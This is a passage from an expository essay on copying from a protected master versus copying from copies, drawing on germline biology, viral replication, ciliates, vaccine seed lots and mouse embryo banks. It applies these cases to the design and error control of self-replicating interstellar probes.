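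Starting each generation from one cell therefore removes most of the long-term benefit of cheating, whether or not the germline separates early. Early separation does not end competition between cells, since mutant stem cells still spread in human testes.

The problem is more serious when a body forms from cells that already differ. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos give the example of *Dictyostelium*, a slime mould whose amoebae live separately until food runs out, then gather into a stalk that holds up a mass of spores. The stalk amoebae die, so a lineage that avoids joining the stalk can exploit the others. Fused *Botryllus* colonies have a similar problem.

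Corals also skip the single-cell stage whenever they spread by fragments, because a fragment has many stem cells and can contain both normal and mutant lineages. If Buss's explanation is right, selection for early separation should be especially strong in a coral that has spread this way for centuries. The evidence from *Acropora* suggests that early separation has not evolved there. One reason may be that a polyp full of selfish cells tends to die while the rest of the colony survives, so selection among polyps limits the spread of such cells.

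### Sparing one copy from damaging work

Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos propose defining soma as any cells that leave no descendants in the next generation. Plants and corals also produce many somatic cells under this definition, so early separation is an extreme case of something much more common. We then need to explain why organisms produce somatic cells at all and, as a separate question, why some animals set the germline apart in the embryo.

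One explanation for soma is that some jobs are incompatible with reproduction. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos describe colonies of green algae related to *Volvox*, whose cells beat whip-like flagella to stay near the light. A cell cannot beat its flagella while it divides, so a colony would sink if all its cells divided at once. A colony can avoid this if some of its cells keep swimming and never reproduce.

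The "dirty work" hypothesis adds mutation to this account. Some of the work that keeps an organism alive may damage DNA, so it pays to leave that work to cells whose DNA will not be passed on. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, tested the idea with computer programs that copy themselves. Each program acted as a cell, and a group of programs acted as a multicellular organism. The experiment worked as follows:

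1. At the start, all the cells in a group were alike, and any of them could found a new group.
2. Cells could evolve the ability to perform logic operations, which made their group reproduce faster.
3. The researchers could make an operation mutagenic, so that a cell that performed it risked changes to its own code.

When the operations caused a moderate amount of mutation, many groups evolved a division of labour. Some cells stopped founding new groups and did more than their share of the damaging work. Others stayed inactive, which protected their code, and founded the next generation. Usually, the work first became concentrated in certain cells that could still reproduce, and those cells gave up reproduction only later.

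The inactive programs are much like a protected master, and the experiment shows that selection can produce such an arrangement without anyone designing it. But the researchers chose how mutagenic the work was, so the experiment doesn't show whether work in real cells causes enough damage to have the same effect.

The evidence from living things is mixed. We might expect heavy damage to the body cells of plants and corals, because both live in bright light and contain cells that release oxygen through photosynthesis (in corals, these are algae living in their tissue). Yet López-Nandam and colleagues did not find the pattern typical of ultraviolet damage in their corals' mutations. Even if the damage is heavy, the hypothesis predicts only that some lineage should be spared, and the slowly dividing stem cells in a plant's growing tip might be spared without separating early.

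Radzvilavicius and colleagues point out that the testes are also an odd place to find an inactive copy, because they have a high metabolic rate and produce sperm throughout life. Eggs are a better candidate. Some biologists have proposed that the egg's mitochondria serve as inactive templates, while sperm mitochondria wear out through use and the embryo destroys them.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues list several problems with the idea that female germ cells keep inactive mitochondria as templates. Offspring usually inherit mitochondria from only one parent, even in species where both gametes swim and should suffer equal wear. Plants and corals produce eggs without setting aside templates early in development. In some animals, including clams and their relatives, the mitochondria in female germ cells seem to be active. Most mitochondrial mutations in animals with an early germline also appear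 to come from copying errors, which inactivity prevents only if it reduces copying.

### Fewer copying errors or more variation

Radzvilavicius and colleagues' own explanation also concerns mitochondria and directly addresses when germ cells separate. Their model compares organisms that form gametes after three rounds of cell division with organisms that form them after ten. A germline that separates early divides less and so has fewer copying errors, but its mitochondrial DNA still accumulates damage over time.

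Late separation has a different benefit. Before a cell divides, its mitochondria double in number, and the daughter cells then receive them at random, so one daughter may get more mutant mitochondria than the other. After many divisions, the number of mutant mitochondria varies widely between cells, and a few cells may have hardly any, even though the average has risen.

Selection can make use of these differences. In the model, a cell with *m* mutant mitochondria out of a total of *M* has a fitness of

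1 − (*m*/*M*)²

when the mutations are as harmful as large deletions. A cell can therefore tolerate some mutants with little effect, but its fitness falls faster as the number grows. Suppose 30 per cent of the mitochondria in every egg are mutant. All the offspring are then equally fit, and selection cannot improve matters. If half the eggs have 10 per cent and half have 50 per cent, the average is the same, but the offspring's fitness is 0.99 or 0.75. Once selection has acted, the average falls to about 27 per cent.

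In the model, separating the germline early does better when copying errors are common compared with damage. When copying errors are rare, dividing more often does little harm and the extra variation is useful, so late separation does better. Late separation also does better when damage is the main source of mutations, because separating early doesn't prevent damage.

In this model, early separation of the germline became harder to evolve as body complexity rose from one tissue to eight. This follows from the assumption that an organism is only as healthy as its worst tissue. With more tissues, there is a greater chance that one will receive many mutants, so it matters more that some gametes start with very few.

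If the model is right, plants, corals and sponges should have low rates of mitochondrial copying errors, and most animals with an early germline should have higher ones. The evidence broadly fits, since mitochondrial DNA evolves slowly in most plants, corals and sponges, and much faster in most other animals. Radzvilavicius and colleagues suggest that copying errors became more common when animals began to hunt and flee in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, because active tissues need more frequent renewal.

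The fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Plants, corals and sponges stay in one place, grow by adding similar parts, and often live for a very long time. Exceptions within each group are more informative, and some count against the model. A few plants, including some species of *Silene* and *Plantago*, have mitochondrial DNA that mutates unusually fast, but they still make flowers from their growing tips. Planarians move and hunt, yet they make germ cells from neoblasts.

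The model also has far fewer cell divisions than real animals do. Radzvilavicius and colleagues chose the numbers to keep the calculations manageable, and argue that only the relative sizes of the rates matter. The result therefore depends heavily on the balance between copying errors and damage. In the chromosomes of human germ cells, most mutations seem to build up with time rather than with the number of divisions. If mitochondria did the same, selection in the model would favour late separation in humans as well.

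The model does account for the death of most egg cells, which the other explanations leave out. Large eggs hold so many mitochondria that the proportion of mutants varies little by chance from egg to egg, which gives selection less variation to act on. The model suggests that an early germline can restore some of this variation by producing far more egg cells than it needs, most of which then die at random. Colnaghi and colleagues' later model, from the same research group, attributes much of that death to mitochondrial transfer instead.

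Fungi may help decide between these explanations. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos cite a 2025 study of a basidiomycete, a member of the group that includes most mushrooms. The lineages that lead to its spores mutate less than the rest of the fungus, and this difference begins before the fruiting body forms. Like a plant, the fungus is immobile and has rigid cell walls, so Buss's argument about walls would not predict early separation. However, fungal threads can fuse and mix their nuclei, so selfish lineages can spread despite the walls. The dirty work hypothesis would also predict the lower mutation rate. The mitochondrial model could explain the case too, but only if copying errors in the fungus's mitochondria were common compared with damage.

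## Copying from one original compared with copying from copies

A simple calculation shows the effect of copying from a protected original more clearly than a comparison of plants, corals and mammals, which differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate it. Evidence from some viruses, single-celled organisms, vaccines and laboratory mice comes close to testing the effect.

### How errors add up

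Suppose each copying step adds *u* errors on average, and nothing corrects them later. A direct copy of the original then has *u* errors on average. A copy of that copy inherits those errors and adds its own, so it has 2*u*. At copy depth *k*, the average is

*k* × *u*.

To make *N* direct copies, a copier has to go back to the original *N* times, but every copy has a depth of 1. A faster method is to double the number of copies in each round. Von Neumann's 1949 copier, which replaces each description with two new ones, would do this if it kept running. After *k* rounds there are 2ᵏ copies, all at depth *k*, so

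*k* = log₂ *N*.

For example, let *u* be 0.01 and *N* be 1,024. Direct copies have an average of 0.01 errors each. Doubling takes ten rounds, so the copies it produces have an average of 0.1 errors each. If errors occur independently, the share of copies with no errors is e⁻ᵏᵘ, which is about 99 per cent for direct copying and 90 per cent for doubling.

The difference is smaller if each old description survives and the copier adds one new copy beside it. Depths then range from 0 to 10 and average 5. Going from one description to 1,024 now takes 1,023 copying steps by either method, so about ten new errors arise in both cases. But doubling also copies earlier errors, so those ten appear about 51 times in total in the finished set.

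Doubling also spreads errors unevenly. When every copy is made from the original, an error in one copy affects only that copy, but an error in the first round of doubling can end up in half of the final copies. If many copiers each produced a set by doubling, most sets would lack any particular error and a few would contain it many times.

A variant can spread by selection only if something copies it. If every copy comes from the original, an error that would make a description quicker to copy cannot spread. It can spread if the copies are also copied, so that the number of descriptions doubles each round. If the variant then leaves 2.2 copies per round instead of 2, after ten rounds it will be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as common as it would otherwise have been.

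Direct copying is slow, and any error in the original goes into every later copy, with no sound version left to compete with it.

### Viruses that copy one template

A virus has to turn the genome that enters a cell into many new ones. Virologists call copying from a single template "stamping machine" replication, and copying from copies "geometric" replication. *Mechanisms of viral mutation* treats these as two ends of a range.

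Researchers can tell which method a virus uses by how unevenly its errors are spread. They infect many cells with one virus each and compare the number of mutants each cell releases. If all the copies come from one template, the numbers should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the virus copies its copies, a few cells release large groups of mutants and the variance is much higher. In 1951 Salvador Luria used this test to show that T2, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria), copies its copies.

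Chao, Rang and Wong (2002), in *Distribution of Spontaneous Mutants and Inferences about the Replication Mode*, tested the phage φ6. They started with a strain that had lost the ability to grow in its usual host and counted the viruses that had regained it through a new mutation. Because such mutations are rare, they pooled the output of about 793 infected cells on each of 1,650 plates. They found none of these mutants on 1,404 plates, one on 205, two on 32, and between three and eight on seven.

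The other two plates had 69 and 79 mutants. An infected cell releases about 76 viruses, so on each of these plates, one cell had probably been infected by a virus that was already a mutant. Without these two plates, the variance was 1.37 times the mean, close to the value expected from a single template. The simulations matched the data best when a new genome had about a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of becoming a template itself.

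Chao and colleagues concluded that about 99 per cent of infections use only the original template. This seems too high, because in the simulation they describe, each new genome gets another chance to become a template in every round. Over about 75 rounds, this produces at least one extra template in roughly a quarter of infections. Most of the extra templates would appear late and produce few copies, so most copies would still come from the original.

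Qβ, another phage, has a single-stranded RNA genome. It makes a complementary strand and then copies new genomes from that strand, so even single-template copying takes two steps. García-Villada and Drake (2012), in *The Three Faces of Riboviral Spontaneous Mutation*, estimated about 0.04 mutations per genome in each step, or 0.08 per infection.

They ran the test with two Qβ mutants. The results for one fitted a Poisson distribution very well. The other had too many plates with several mutants. For example, ten plates had four mutants each, when they expected about three such plates. They suspect that some of these mutations arose in the complementary strand, which then passed the error to every genome copied from it. A faulty master design would likewise pass its error to every probe copied from it.

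Turnip mosaic virus seems to use both methods. *Dynamics of a plant RNA virus intracellular accumulation* estimates that about 93 per cent of its genomes come from copying a single template and 7 per cent from copying copies.

### Viruses that copy their copies

Poliovirus relies much more on copying its copies. In *Experimentally guided models reveal replication principles that shape the mutation distribution*, Schulte, Draghi and colleagues (2015) measured viral RNA and new virus particles in infected human cells over several hours and fitted a model to the results. They estimated that new viruses are on average five generations removed from the virus that infected the cell, and some are up to ten.

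Each poliovirus generation also takes two copying steps, so the average depth is about ten. At 2 × 10⁻⁵ mutations per base per step, the new genomes should have

10 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁴ mutations per base.

Schulte and colleagues calculated the rate per step from this frequency, which other researchers had observed, so the match is not a test by itself. But the rate also agrees with estimates from lethal mutations. A genome with a lethal mutation cannot multiply, so later copying does not inflate the count.

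Mutants were also spread unevenly across the simulated infections, as expected. Of the infections of typical size, 79 per cent produced no copies of a given mutation and 8 per cent produced five or more. A Poisson distribution with the same mean would have given 22.5 and 1.8 per cent.

Selection can therefore start inside a single infected cell. In the model, mutants that replicated slowly became less common before the new viruses left the cell, and a faster-replicating mutant that arose early could leave hundreds or thousands of descendants. But selection had little effect on some serious faults. An 80 per cent reduction in the ability to form the sites where the virus copies its RNA lowered a mutant's frequency by only 0.6 to 4.6 per cent, because normal genomes in the same cell made up for the fault. The fault could then cause trouble in a later infection.

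### When a single template is worth the delay

Chao and colleagues calculated how much a virus would gain by copying from one template to produce 100 new genomes. Doubling would take 6.6 rounds and single-template copying 99. The benefit depends on the error rate:

| Errors per genome per copy | Error-free genomes, single template | Error-free genomes, doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (typical DNA virus) | 99.8% | 98.7% |
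| 1 (high, but reported for many RNA viruses) | 37% | 0.14% |

We might therefore expect RNA viruses to use a single template and DNA viruses to copy their copies, but the evidence is mixed. T2 and another phage, φX174, are both DNA viruses with similar mutation rates, but φX174, unlike T2, seems to copy from one or a few templates. Poliovirus, an RNA virus, copies its copies. A virus may gain more from speed than it loses through errors, a trade-off that *The evolutionary dynamics of viruses* describes. Alternatively, its copying method may be a side effect of how its enzymes work.

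A low copy depth also does not keep copies accurate if each step introduces many errors. According to *Single-cell mutation rate of turnip crinkle virus (-)-strand replication intermediates*, turnip crinkle virus rarely copies a new genome again in the cell that made it, but each new genome still has about 0.69 new errors on average, so only about half have none.

The benefit of a single template lasts for one infection, because the genome of each virus that infects a cell becomes the template there. Later viruses cannot be copied from the first genome. After ten successive infections, a Qβ genome is at least 20 copying steps from the original.

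These viruses differ in their enzymes and hosts as well as in copy depth. A laboratory method for copying the DNA of a single human cell allows a closer comparison. Gonzalez-Pena, Natarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate genomic variant detection in single cells with primary template-directed amplification*, used the same enzyme as an older method but added chemicals that stop each new strand early. The enzyme makes few further copies of these short strands, so more of the final DNA is copied directly from the cell's own DNA.

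With the new method, a smaller share of the copies had apparent errors than with any other method the researchers compared, as we would expect if fewer errors were multiplying. But the new method also copied the genome more evenly, which makes real variants easier to distinguish from errors, so copying from the original may not explain all of the improvement.

### The two nuclei of ciliates

Ciliates are single-celled organisms with two kinds of nucleus. The macronucleus provides the RNA the cell needs to live and grow. The micronucleus holds the germline copy of the genome, which the cell does not transcribe during ordinary growth. When a ciliate reproduces sexually, it discards its old macronucleus and makes a new one from germline DNA.

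A ciliate's two nuclei are much like a protected master and a working copy, except that the cell copies both every time it divides. Ciliates can therefore show what happens when an organism doesn't use its master, but not what happens when the master is rarely copied.

*Low Base-Substitution Mutation Rate in the Germline Genome of the Ciliate Tetrahymena* (Long, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports on lines of *Tetrahymena thermophila*, most of which had divided about 1,000 times. The lines were repeatedly restarted from a single cell, which limited the effect of selection. The researchers could not sequence the silent nucleus directly, so they bred cells whose working nuclei came from it. They confirmed only five single-letter mutations in eight lines, which gives a rate of 7.6 × 10⁻¹² per base pair per division. With so few mutations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 12 ×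 10⁻¹².

Long, Doak and Lynch (2018), in *Limited Mutation-Rate Variation Within the Paramecium aurelia Species Complex*, found a mutation rate of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ in each of two *Paramecium* species, and an earlier study found 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ in a third. These rates are close to Milholland and colleagues' estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the human germline. The *Tetrahymena* rate is about a quarter of the human estimate.

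The silence of the nucleus may indirectly explain these low rates. A harmful mutation in the working nucleus can slow the cell's growth immediately, but the same mutation in the silent nucleus has no effect until the cell's descendants reproduce sexually and start using that DNA. All the mutations accumulated since the last sexual generation then take effect together, so selection against a variant that makes copying less accurate should be stronger than if each division's errors took effect separately.

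*Tetrahymena* cells must divide at least 50 to 100 times after sexual reproduction before they can mate again. With 104 million base pairs in one set of chromosomes, 100 divisions produce

100 × 104,000,000 × 7.6 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 0.08 mutations.

Long, Winter and colleagues note that this is much closer to the number other organisms with cell nuclei gain in a single round of copying. *Extraordinary genome stability in the ciliate Paramecium tetraurelia* similarly reports that this species has a very low mutation rate per division, but a rate per sexual cycle comparable to that of multicellular species with similar-sized genomes.

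Ciliates also have very large populations, which under the drift-barrier hypothesis should let selection favour even small improvements in accuracy. Measuring mutation rates in the working nucleus could help distinguish the two explanations. If the silence of the germline nucleus matters, and the two nuclei can evolve different mutation rates, the rate should be higher in the working nucleus. A large population alone would not obviously cause a difference.

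Serious faults can also go unnoticed in the silent nucleus. After its DNA came into use, the *Tetrahymena* lines grew only 38 to 65 per cent as fast as their ancestor. The slowest line had no confirmed single-letter mutation. Long, Winter and colleagues suspect changes they did not look for, such as gained, lost or rearranged pieces of DNA, or inheritance that does not depend on the DNA sequence.

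The working nucleus deteriorates in a different way. It divides its chromosomes imprecisely, so some daughter cells get too many copies of a chromosome and others too few. *Experimental Evolution in Tetrahymena* describes an experiment in which *T. thermophila* populations soon died out, probably for this reason. *Paramecium* also deteriorates unless it periodically replaces its working nucleus. In the 2018 study, the researchers starved their *Paramecium* every three weeks to make the cells fertilise themselves and form new working nuclei. Replacing the nucleus removes the damage but brings into use any mutations that the silent nucleus has gained.

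### Vaccine strains and seed lots

BCG (Bacillus Calmette-Guérin), the tuberculosis vaccine, consists of live bacteria, so manufacturers have to keep growing more of them. It comes from *Mycobacterium bovis*, which causes tuberculosis in cattle. According to *Novel genome polymorphisms in BCG vaccine strains and impact on efficacy*, researchers transferred a culture to fresh medium 230 times between 1908 and 1921. This copying from copies produced the vaccine, as the bacteria lost much of their ability to cause disease over those years.

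The bacteria kept changing after that. *Mapping the phylogeny and lineage history of geographically distinct BCG vaccine strains* reports that the vaccine went to at least 60 laboratories. Each laboratory kept its own culture alive by repeated transfers, or passages. *Genomic characteristics of two most widely used BCG vaccine strains* gives a total of more than 1,000 passages before the 1960s.

Each passage involves many cell divisions. If the bacteria multiply 1,000-fold between passages, for example, they double about ten times, so 1,000 passages along one line would add about 10,000 copying steps. Selection also acted on the bacteria, because those that grew well in the laboratory left more descendants whether or not they made a good vaccine.

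Researchers identified the changes by comparing the strains' DNA. All BCG strains lack a piece of DNA called RD1, which *M. bovis* needs to cause serious disease, so it must have disappeared before the vaccine was sent out. Another piece, RD2, is missing only from strains that left the Pasteur Institute from about 1931. *Genomic expression catalogue of a global collection of BCG vaccine strains* compared the full genomes of 14 strains and found single-letter changes, gained and lost pieces, and differences in the number of copies of some stretches. The strains also differed in gene activity, including that of genes for metabolism.

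It is much less clear whether these changes made the vaccine worse. In trials, BCG's protection against lung tuberculosis in adults has ranged from 0 to 80 per cent. Differences between vaccine strains may be one reason, but people's genes, earlier exposure to related bacteria and the local strains of tuberculosis could also matter.

In the 1960s vaccine manufacturers began to freeze-dry and store large batches of bacteria, called seed lots, and to start new production from a stored sample instead of the latest culture. *The effect of in vitro consecutive passages and culture medium* notes that the World Health Organization advises against making vaccine from a culture more than 12 passages from the master seed lot. At ten doublings per passage, the limit is about 120 copying steps, however many years production continues.

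The strains had already diverged when the seed lots were made, so each lot preserved the changes in its own strain, and none could restore the bacteria of 1921.

A seed lot is a population of bacteria, so it can also contain several genetic variants. *Genome sequences of BCG Pasteur ATCC 35734 and its derivative* cites work that found such mixtures in seed lots and commercial vaccine of a Japanese strain. *First insight into the whole-genome sequence variations in Mycobacterium bovis BCG-1 (Russia)* compared three Russian seed lots with bacteria from children who had become ill after vaccination, mostly with bone infections. One seed lot shared variants with two of the six samples descended from it, and these variants were more common in those samples than in the seed lot. The variants may have helped the bacteria grow in the children, or they may have become common by chance. Either way,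 a variant that is rare in a stored stock can become common when the stock grows, and a test of the stock's most common sequence could miss it.

### Frozen mouse embryos

Breeders keep inbred strains of laboratory mice nearly uniform by mating brothers with sisters, but new mutations still appear. Lindsay and colleagues estimate that a mouse inherits about 20 new mutations, or ten in each set of chromosomes. Without selection, about ten mutations per generation should eventually spread throughout the inbred line. After 100 generations, the line would differ from its founders at about 1,000 positions in the DNA. Two colonies bred separately for that long would differ at about 2,000.

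The Jackson Laboratory, a large supplier of research mice in the United States, limits the build-up of genetic differences by restarting its main breeding colonies from frozen embryos about every five generations. It thaws embryos from an earlier stock, implants them in foster mothers and breeds from the young. Five generations add only about 50 differences, and the next restart removes them.

Restarting a mouse colony from frozen embryos cannot remove a mutation that the embryos already carried. The widely used strain C57BL/6J, for example, lacks part of the gene *Nnt*, which affects blood sugar control. The strain had carried this fault for about 20 years before researchers identified it in the 2000s, and embryos frozen during that time have it too.

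Each restart also uses up frozen embryos, and some do not survive thawing. When few are left, the breeders have to freeze new ones from living mice, and any mutations those mice have gained become part of the new stock. Frozen embryos make no copying errors, but they can't repair damage from background radiation, so the damage builds up until someone thaws them.

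## How a protected master would work in a self-replicating probe

A vaccine manufacturer keeps its seed lot nearby and can go back to it, but a probe at another star is years from home even by radio, so its daughters must get their design another way. The parent could copy its own master for them, the home civilisation could transmit the design, or the builders could restrict reproduction to a few controlled sites.

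### The dispute between Sagan and Tipler

Copying errors in probes became part of a dispute about extraterrestrial life. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation capable of interstellar travel would explore with self-replicating probes, because it would pay for only the first few. The probes would fill the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age. Nobody has found one in the solar system, so Tipler concluded that no such civilisation exists elsewhere.

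According to Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI*, the astronomer Carl Sagan objected that self-replicating probes would evolve and diverge, and that responsible civilisations would avoid that risk by sending only signals. The computer scientist Michael Arbib had a similar worry. In a passage quoted by Freitas and Merkle (2004) in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he imagines machines that reproduce as they spread out from a home planet, then asks, "What if they start to mutate?"

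Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, replies to Sagan that every civilisation would have to show the same restraint, since a single exception could fill the Galaxy with probes. Ellery also argues that the probes need not evolve, because engineers can make copying extremely accurate and the design has to last for only 23 generations.

Ellery does not say how many offspring per probe the figure of 23 generations assumes. The earlier *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) gives 24 generations, with each probe producing two offspring per generation. The parents survive and keep reproducing, so the population triples each time. Tripling also fits the later figure, since 3²³ is about 94 billion, close to low estimates of the number of stars in the Galaxy. If the parents stopped reproducing after two offspring, the 23rd generation would have only 2²³, or about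 8 million, probes.

The earlier paper's total of 424 billion probes is too high for this model. It adds up the populations of all 24 generations, which counts each surviving probe again in every later generation. The final population would be 3²⁴, or about 282 billion.

A more serious problem is that the figure of 23 generations is only a minimum, because it doesn't take distance into account. Ellery assumes that a typical early journey lasts 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, and so covers ten light years. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a line of probes crossing it in steps of that length would need 10,000 generations. To cross it in 23, each probe would have to travel more than 4,000 light years.

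Accurate copying would not remove every reason for restraint either, because probes with a perfectly copied design could still multiply without limit.

### A sealed master in every probe

A probe that carried its own master could reproduce as follows:

1. The parent follows its working copy to build the daughter's body, including a blank memory.
2. It copies its master into the blank memory.
3. It seals the new copy, which becomes the daughter's master.
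4. The daughter makes a working copy from its own master and begins work.

*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) describes how the second step might work in a machine built from lunar materials. The design would be kept in magnetic core memory, an array of tiny rings, each of which stores one bit (a one or a zero) in the direction of its magnetisation. A head would scan the parent's array and write the same pattern into the daughter's.

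Reading a ring erases its bit, so the machine has to write the bit back each time. A probe that ran its machinery directly from this kind of memory would therefore recopy its design constantly. Ellery suggests core rope memory for a design that will never change. In rope memory, a wire passes through a ring to store a one and around it to store a zero. This would suit a sealed master well, because reading erases nothing and altering a bit would mean rethreading the wire.

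The seal reduces the master's exposure to the probe's daily work. If a software fault corrupted the working copy, the probe could replace that copy from the master, and its daughters would not inherit the fault. Sealing can also avoid unnecessary copying, as with core memory, but it can't remove the copying step between parent and daughter. Each daughter's master is a copy of its parent's, so after 23 generations along one line the copy depth is 23.

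Not every probe would be that far from the original. Each time the population triples, two-thirds of the probes are new and one step further from the original than their parents, so the average distance rises by two-thirds of a step. After 23 rounds, the average is about 15 steps.

An animal's germline has the same limitation, since it too has to copy itself in every generation.

### Instructions broadcast from home

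Ralph Merkle and Eric Drexler developed the idea of a broadcast architecture for molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects with control over the position of individual molecules. Freitas and Merkle describe a central computer that holds the plans and sends simple instructions to many small constructors, which carry them out as they arrive. A constructor can help build another constructor, but it has no plans to pass on. Merkle called these constructors "gutless wonders" because they can do little more than follow an order such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left.

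Freitas and Merkle compare this broadcast design to the way a cell makes proteins. The nucleus sends out RNA copies of genes, and up to ten million ribosomes follow these copies without storing any genes. But when the cell divides, each daughter cell receives its own DNA. Freitas and Merkle point out that living things do not reproduce by broadcast, because they carry their blueprints in every cell.

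If every new machine takes its instructions directly from the original, copy depth stays at one for any number of generations. An error in reception might spoil one machine, but the machines it builds would again take their instructions from the original. The other main advantage is control, since a constructor that loses contact cannot reproduce. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) lists encrypted broadcasts to machines without stored instructions as one example of a safer design.

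A 1980 NASA study considered running a self-replicating lunar factory from Earth in a similar way. A radio signal reaches the Moon in about 1.3 seconds, so a person on Earth could correct a robot arm that slipped. If the arm were at a star ten light years away, reporting the slip and sending back a correction would take 20 years.

An interstellar probe would have to receive the whole design, store it and control its own machinery. The home civilisation could repeat the transmission continuously so that a probe could start receiving on arrival. A design of 10¹² bits would take about 12 days to send at a million bits per second, or 32 years at a thousand. The signal delay would then hold up construction only when the probe needed an answer from home, for instance if the new system lacked a necessary mineral.

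A probe that has stored the design could copy it for its daughters. To keep copy depth at one, the builders would have to make each daughter wait for its own transmission of the design, so the probes would stop reproducing if the transmissions stopped. Ellery sees an advantage in self-replicating probes continuing to spread after the civilisation that sent them has disappeared, but people worried about losing control of the probes might prefer them to stop.

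Relays also add to copy depth. If stations 100 light years apart each received the design and sent it on, a message that crossed the Galaxy would pass through about 1,000 of them. Copying errors could build up along the relays much as they would along a line of probes.

Probes could also combine the two approaches by carrying what they need to get established and receiving the rest later. *More Recent Developments* describes the physicist Max Tegmark's scenario in which probes prepare a planet and then set up a superintelligent AI, perhaps using information from home, to build a human colony. Ellery suggests broadcasting improved designs to existing probes. But a probe that accepts improvements must be able to change its master, so errors in the broadcast could get into the master too.

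### Reproduction at controlled sites

*To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) describes EvoSphere, a system proposed by the computer scientist A. E. Eiben in which robots evolve but cannot build their own offspring. The robots' designs can combine freely to produce new designs, but a single production centre builds all the bodies. New robots learn to control their bodies in a nursery, and only those that then perform well may reproduce. If operators see an unwanted variant, they can shut down the centre, which stops reproduction and evolution but lets existing robots keep working.

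EvoSphere is meant to produce inherited change under supervision. To prevent change instead, the centre could build every probe from the same master, as an ordinary factory does. Each probe would then be a direct copy of the master, with a copy depth of one, and inspectors could compare its design with the master before launch.

A single factory loses the rapid growth that makes self-replication attractive. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take roughly a million years to cross the Galaxy. To build 10¹¹ probes in that time, the factory would have to finish about 270 a day. Ellery and Eiben reject full centralisation as impractical even on the Moon. They would let machines replicate there but make them depend on salt from Earth and metals from central mines near the lunar south pole, so that people could stop replication by cutting off supplies. Ellery notes that this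 would not work for interstellar probes, which have to use whatever materials they find.

A hierarchy of sites would allow faster growth than a single factory. *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check* describes a scheme in which ordinary machines never copy their own instructions but receive them from a master machine, which gets its master copy from a machine one level higher. Each level stores the instructions in a different format, so a machine can supply the level below but cannot make another copy like its own. If each machine supplied 1,000 others, four rounds of copying would be enough for 10¹¹ machines.

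An error in this hierarchy spreads only downwards, so one in an ordinary machine stays there, but one near the top could reach millions of machines. One reader of the proposal objected that it only moves the problem up a level, since the master machines could also go wrong. Another, Thomas Kwa, argued that error-correcting memory would be enough by itself, and the proposal's author largely agreed. Distance is a further difficulty for probes, because either every new system would need higher-level machines within reach, or daughters would have to wait for instructions from far away.

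| Design | Source of a daughter's design | Copy depth after *g* generations | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed master in each probe | Parent's master | *g* | Errors accumulate unless copying is very accurate |
| Broadcast | Transmission from home | 1, plus 1 for each relay | Signal delay and dependence on home |
| Single production site | The site's master | 1 | No exponential growth |

### Correcting and checking copies

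Copy depth matters less if each step adds fewer errors, because the average number of errors is the depth multiplied by the errors per step. Engineers can reduce the errors per step with error-correcting codes, which add bits to a message so that a receiver can find and repair damage.

The simplest code stores three copies and takes a majority vote on each bit. If a bit has a chance *p* of being wrong in each copy, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two copies are wrong is about

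3 × *p*².

When *p* is 10⁻⁹, the result is 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Storing three copies takes three times as much memory, so Ellery and Eiben also describe more efficient codes. A Hamming code, for example, can protect four bits of data with three check bits. Each check bit records whether a different group of three data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it, and the machine can flip it back. But if two bits flip, the machine may flip the wrong bit in response.

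Other codes correct damage to many neighbouring bits, which a particle of radiation might cause. One common version of the Reed–Solomon code adds 32 check symbols to 223 symbols of data and can repair any 16 damaged symbols. Spacecraft often pair this code with another, so that one can repair errors the other misses.

Ellery and Eiben give a typical error rate for spacecraft communications of 10⁻⁶ per bit. They consider 10⁻⁹ routinely achievable and 10⁻¹⁵ desirable. For a design of 10¹² bits, these rates have very different consequences:

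| Errors per bit copied | Average errors added per copy | Average errors at copy depth 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 23 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 23,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.001 | 0.023 |

The rope memory that Ellery describes holds 2.5 million bits per cubic metre. At that density, an illustrative design of 10¹² bits (125 gigabytes) would fill a cube 74 metres on each side. A probe would need either much denser memory or a much shorter design.

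#### Adding a checksum

Suppose the probes achieve the lowest of these error rates, one error for every 10¹⁵ bits copied, and that each of 10¹¹ probes receives one copy of its parent's master. Suppose also that errors are independent and that nothing else alters the masters. The number of new errors is then

10¹¹ × 10¹² × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10⁸.

Later copies inherit these 100 million errors. If the population triples 23 times, about 1.5 per cent of the probes, or 1.5 billion, will have at least one error in their master. If the probes instead cross the Galaxy in 10,000 short steps, those on the far side will average ten errors each.

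The original design can also come with a 256-bit checksum, a number calculated from the whole design so that changing any bit almost certainly changes the number. The parent calculates the checksum of each new copy and compares it with the original checksum. They differ in about one in 1,000 copies, and the parent then throws the copy away and makes another.

A damaged copy could still have the right checksum by chance. If all 2²⁵⁶ possible values are equally likely, the probability is about 10⁻⁷⁷. The expected number of faulty copies that pass the check, across the whole Galaxy, is then

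10⁸ × 10⁻⁷⁷ = 10⁻⁶⁹.

This number depends on how many copies the probes make, not on copy depth, so it is the same for 23 generations as for 10,000. With a reliable check, the probes could copy from copies almost as safely as from the original. The calculation covers only accidental copying errors and assumes that the checking machinery always works, but a failure of that machinery is far more likely than an accidental match.

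The checksum works well during copying because the parent still has an intact master and can copy it again. If radiation damages the master in storage, a checksum can reveal the damage, but the probe needs an error-correcting code or a spare copy to repair it.

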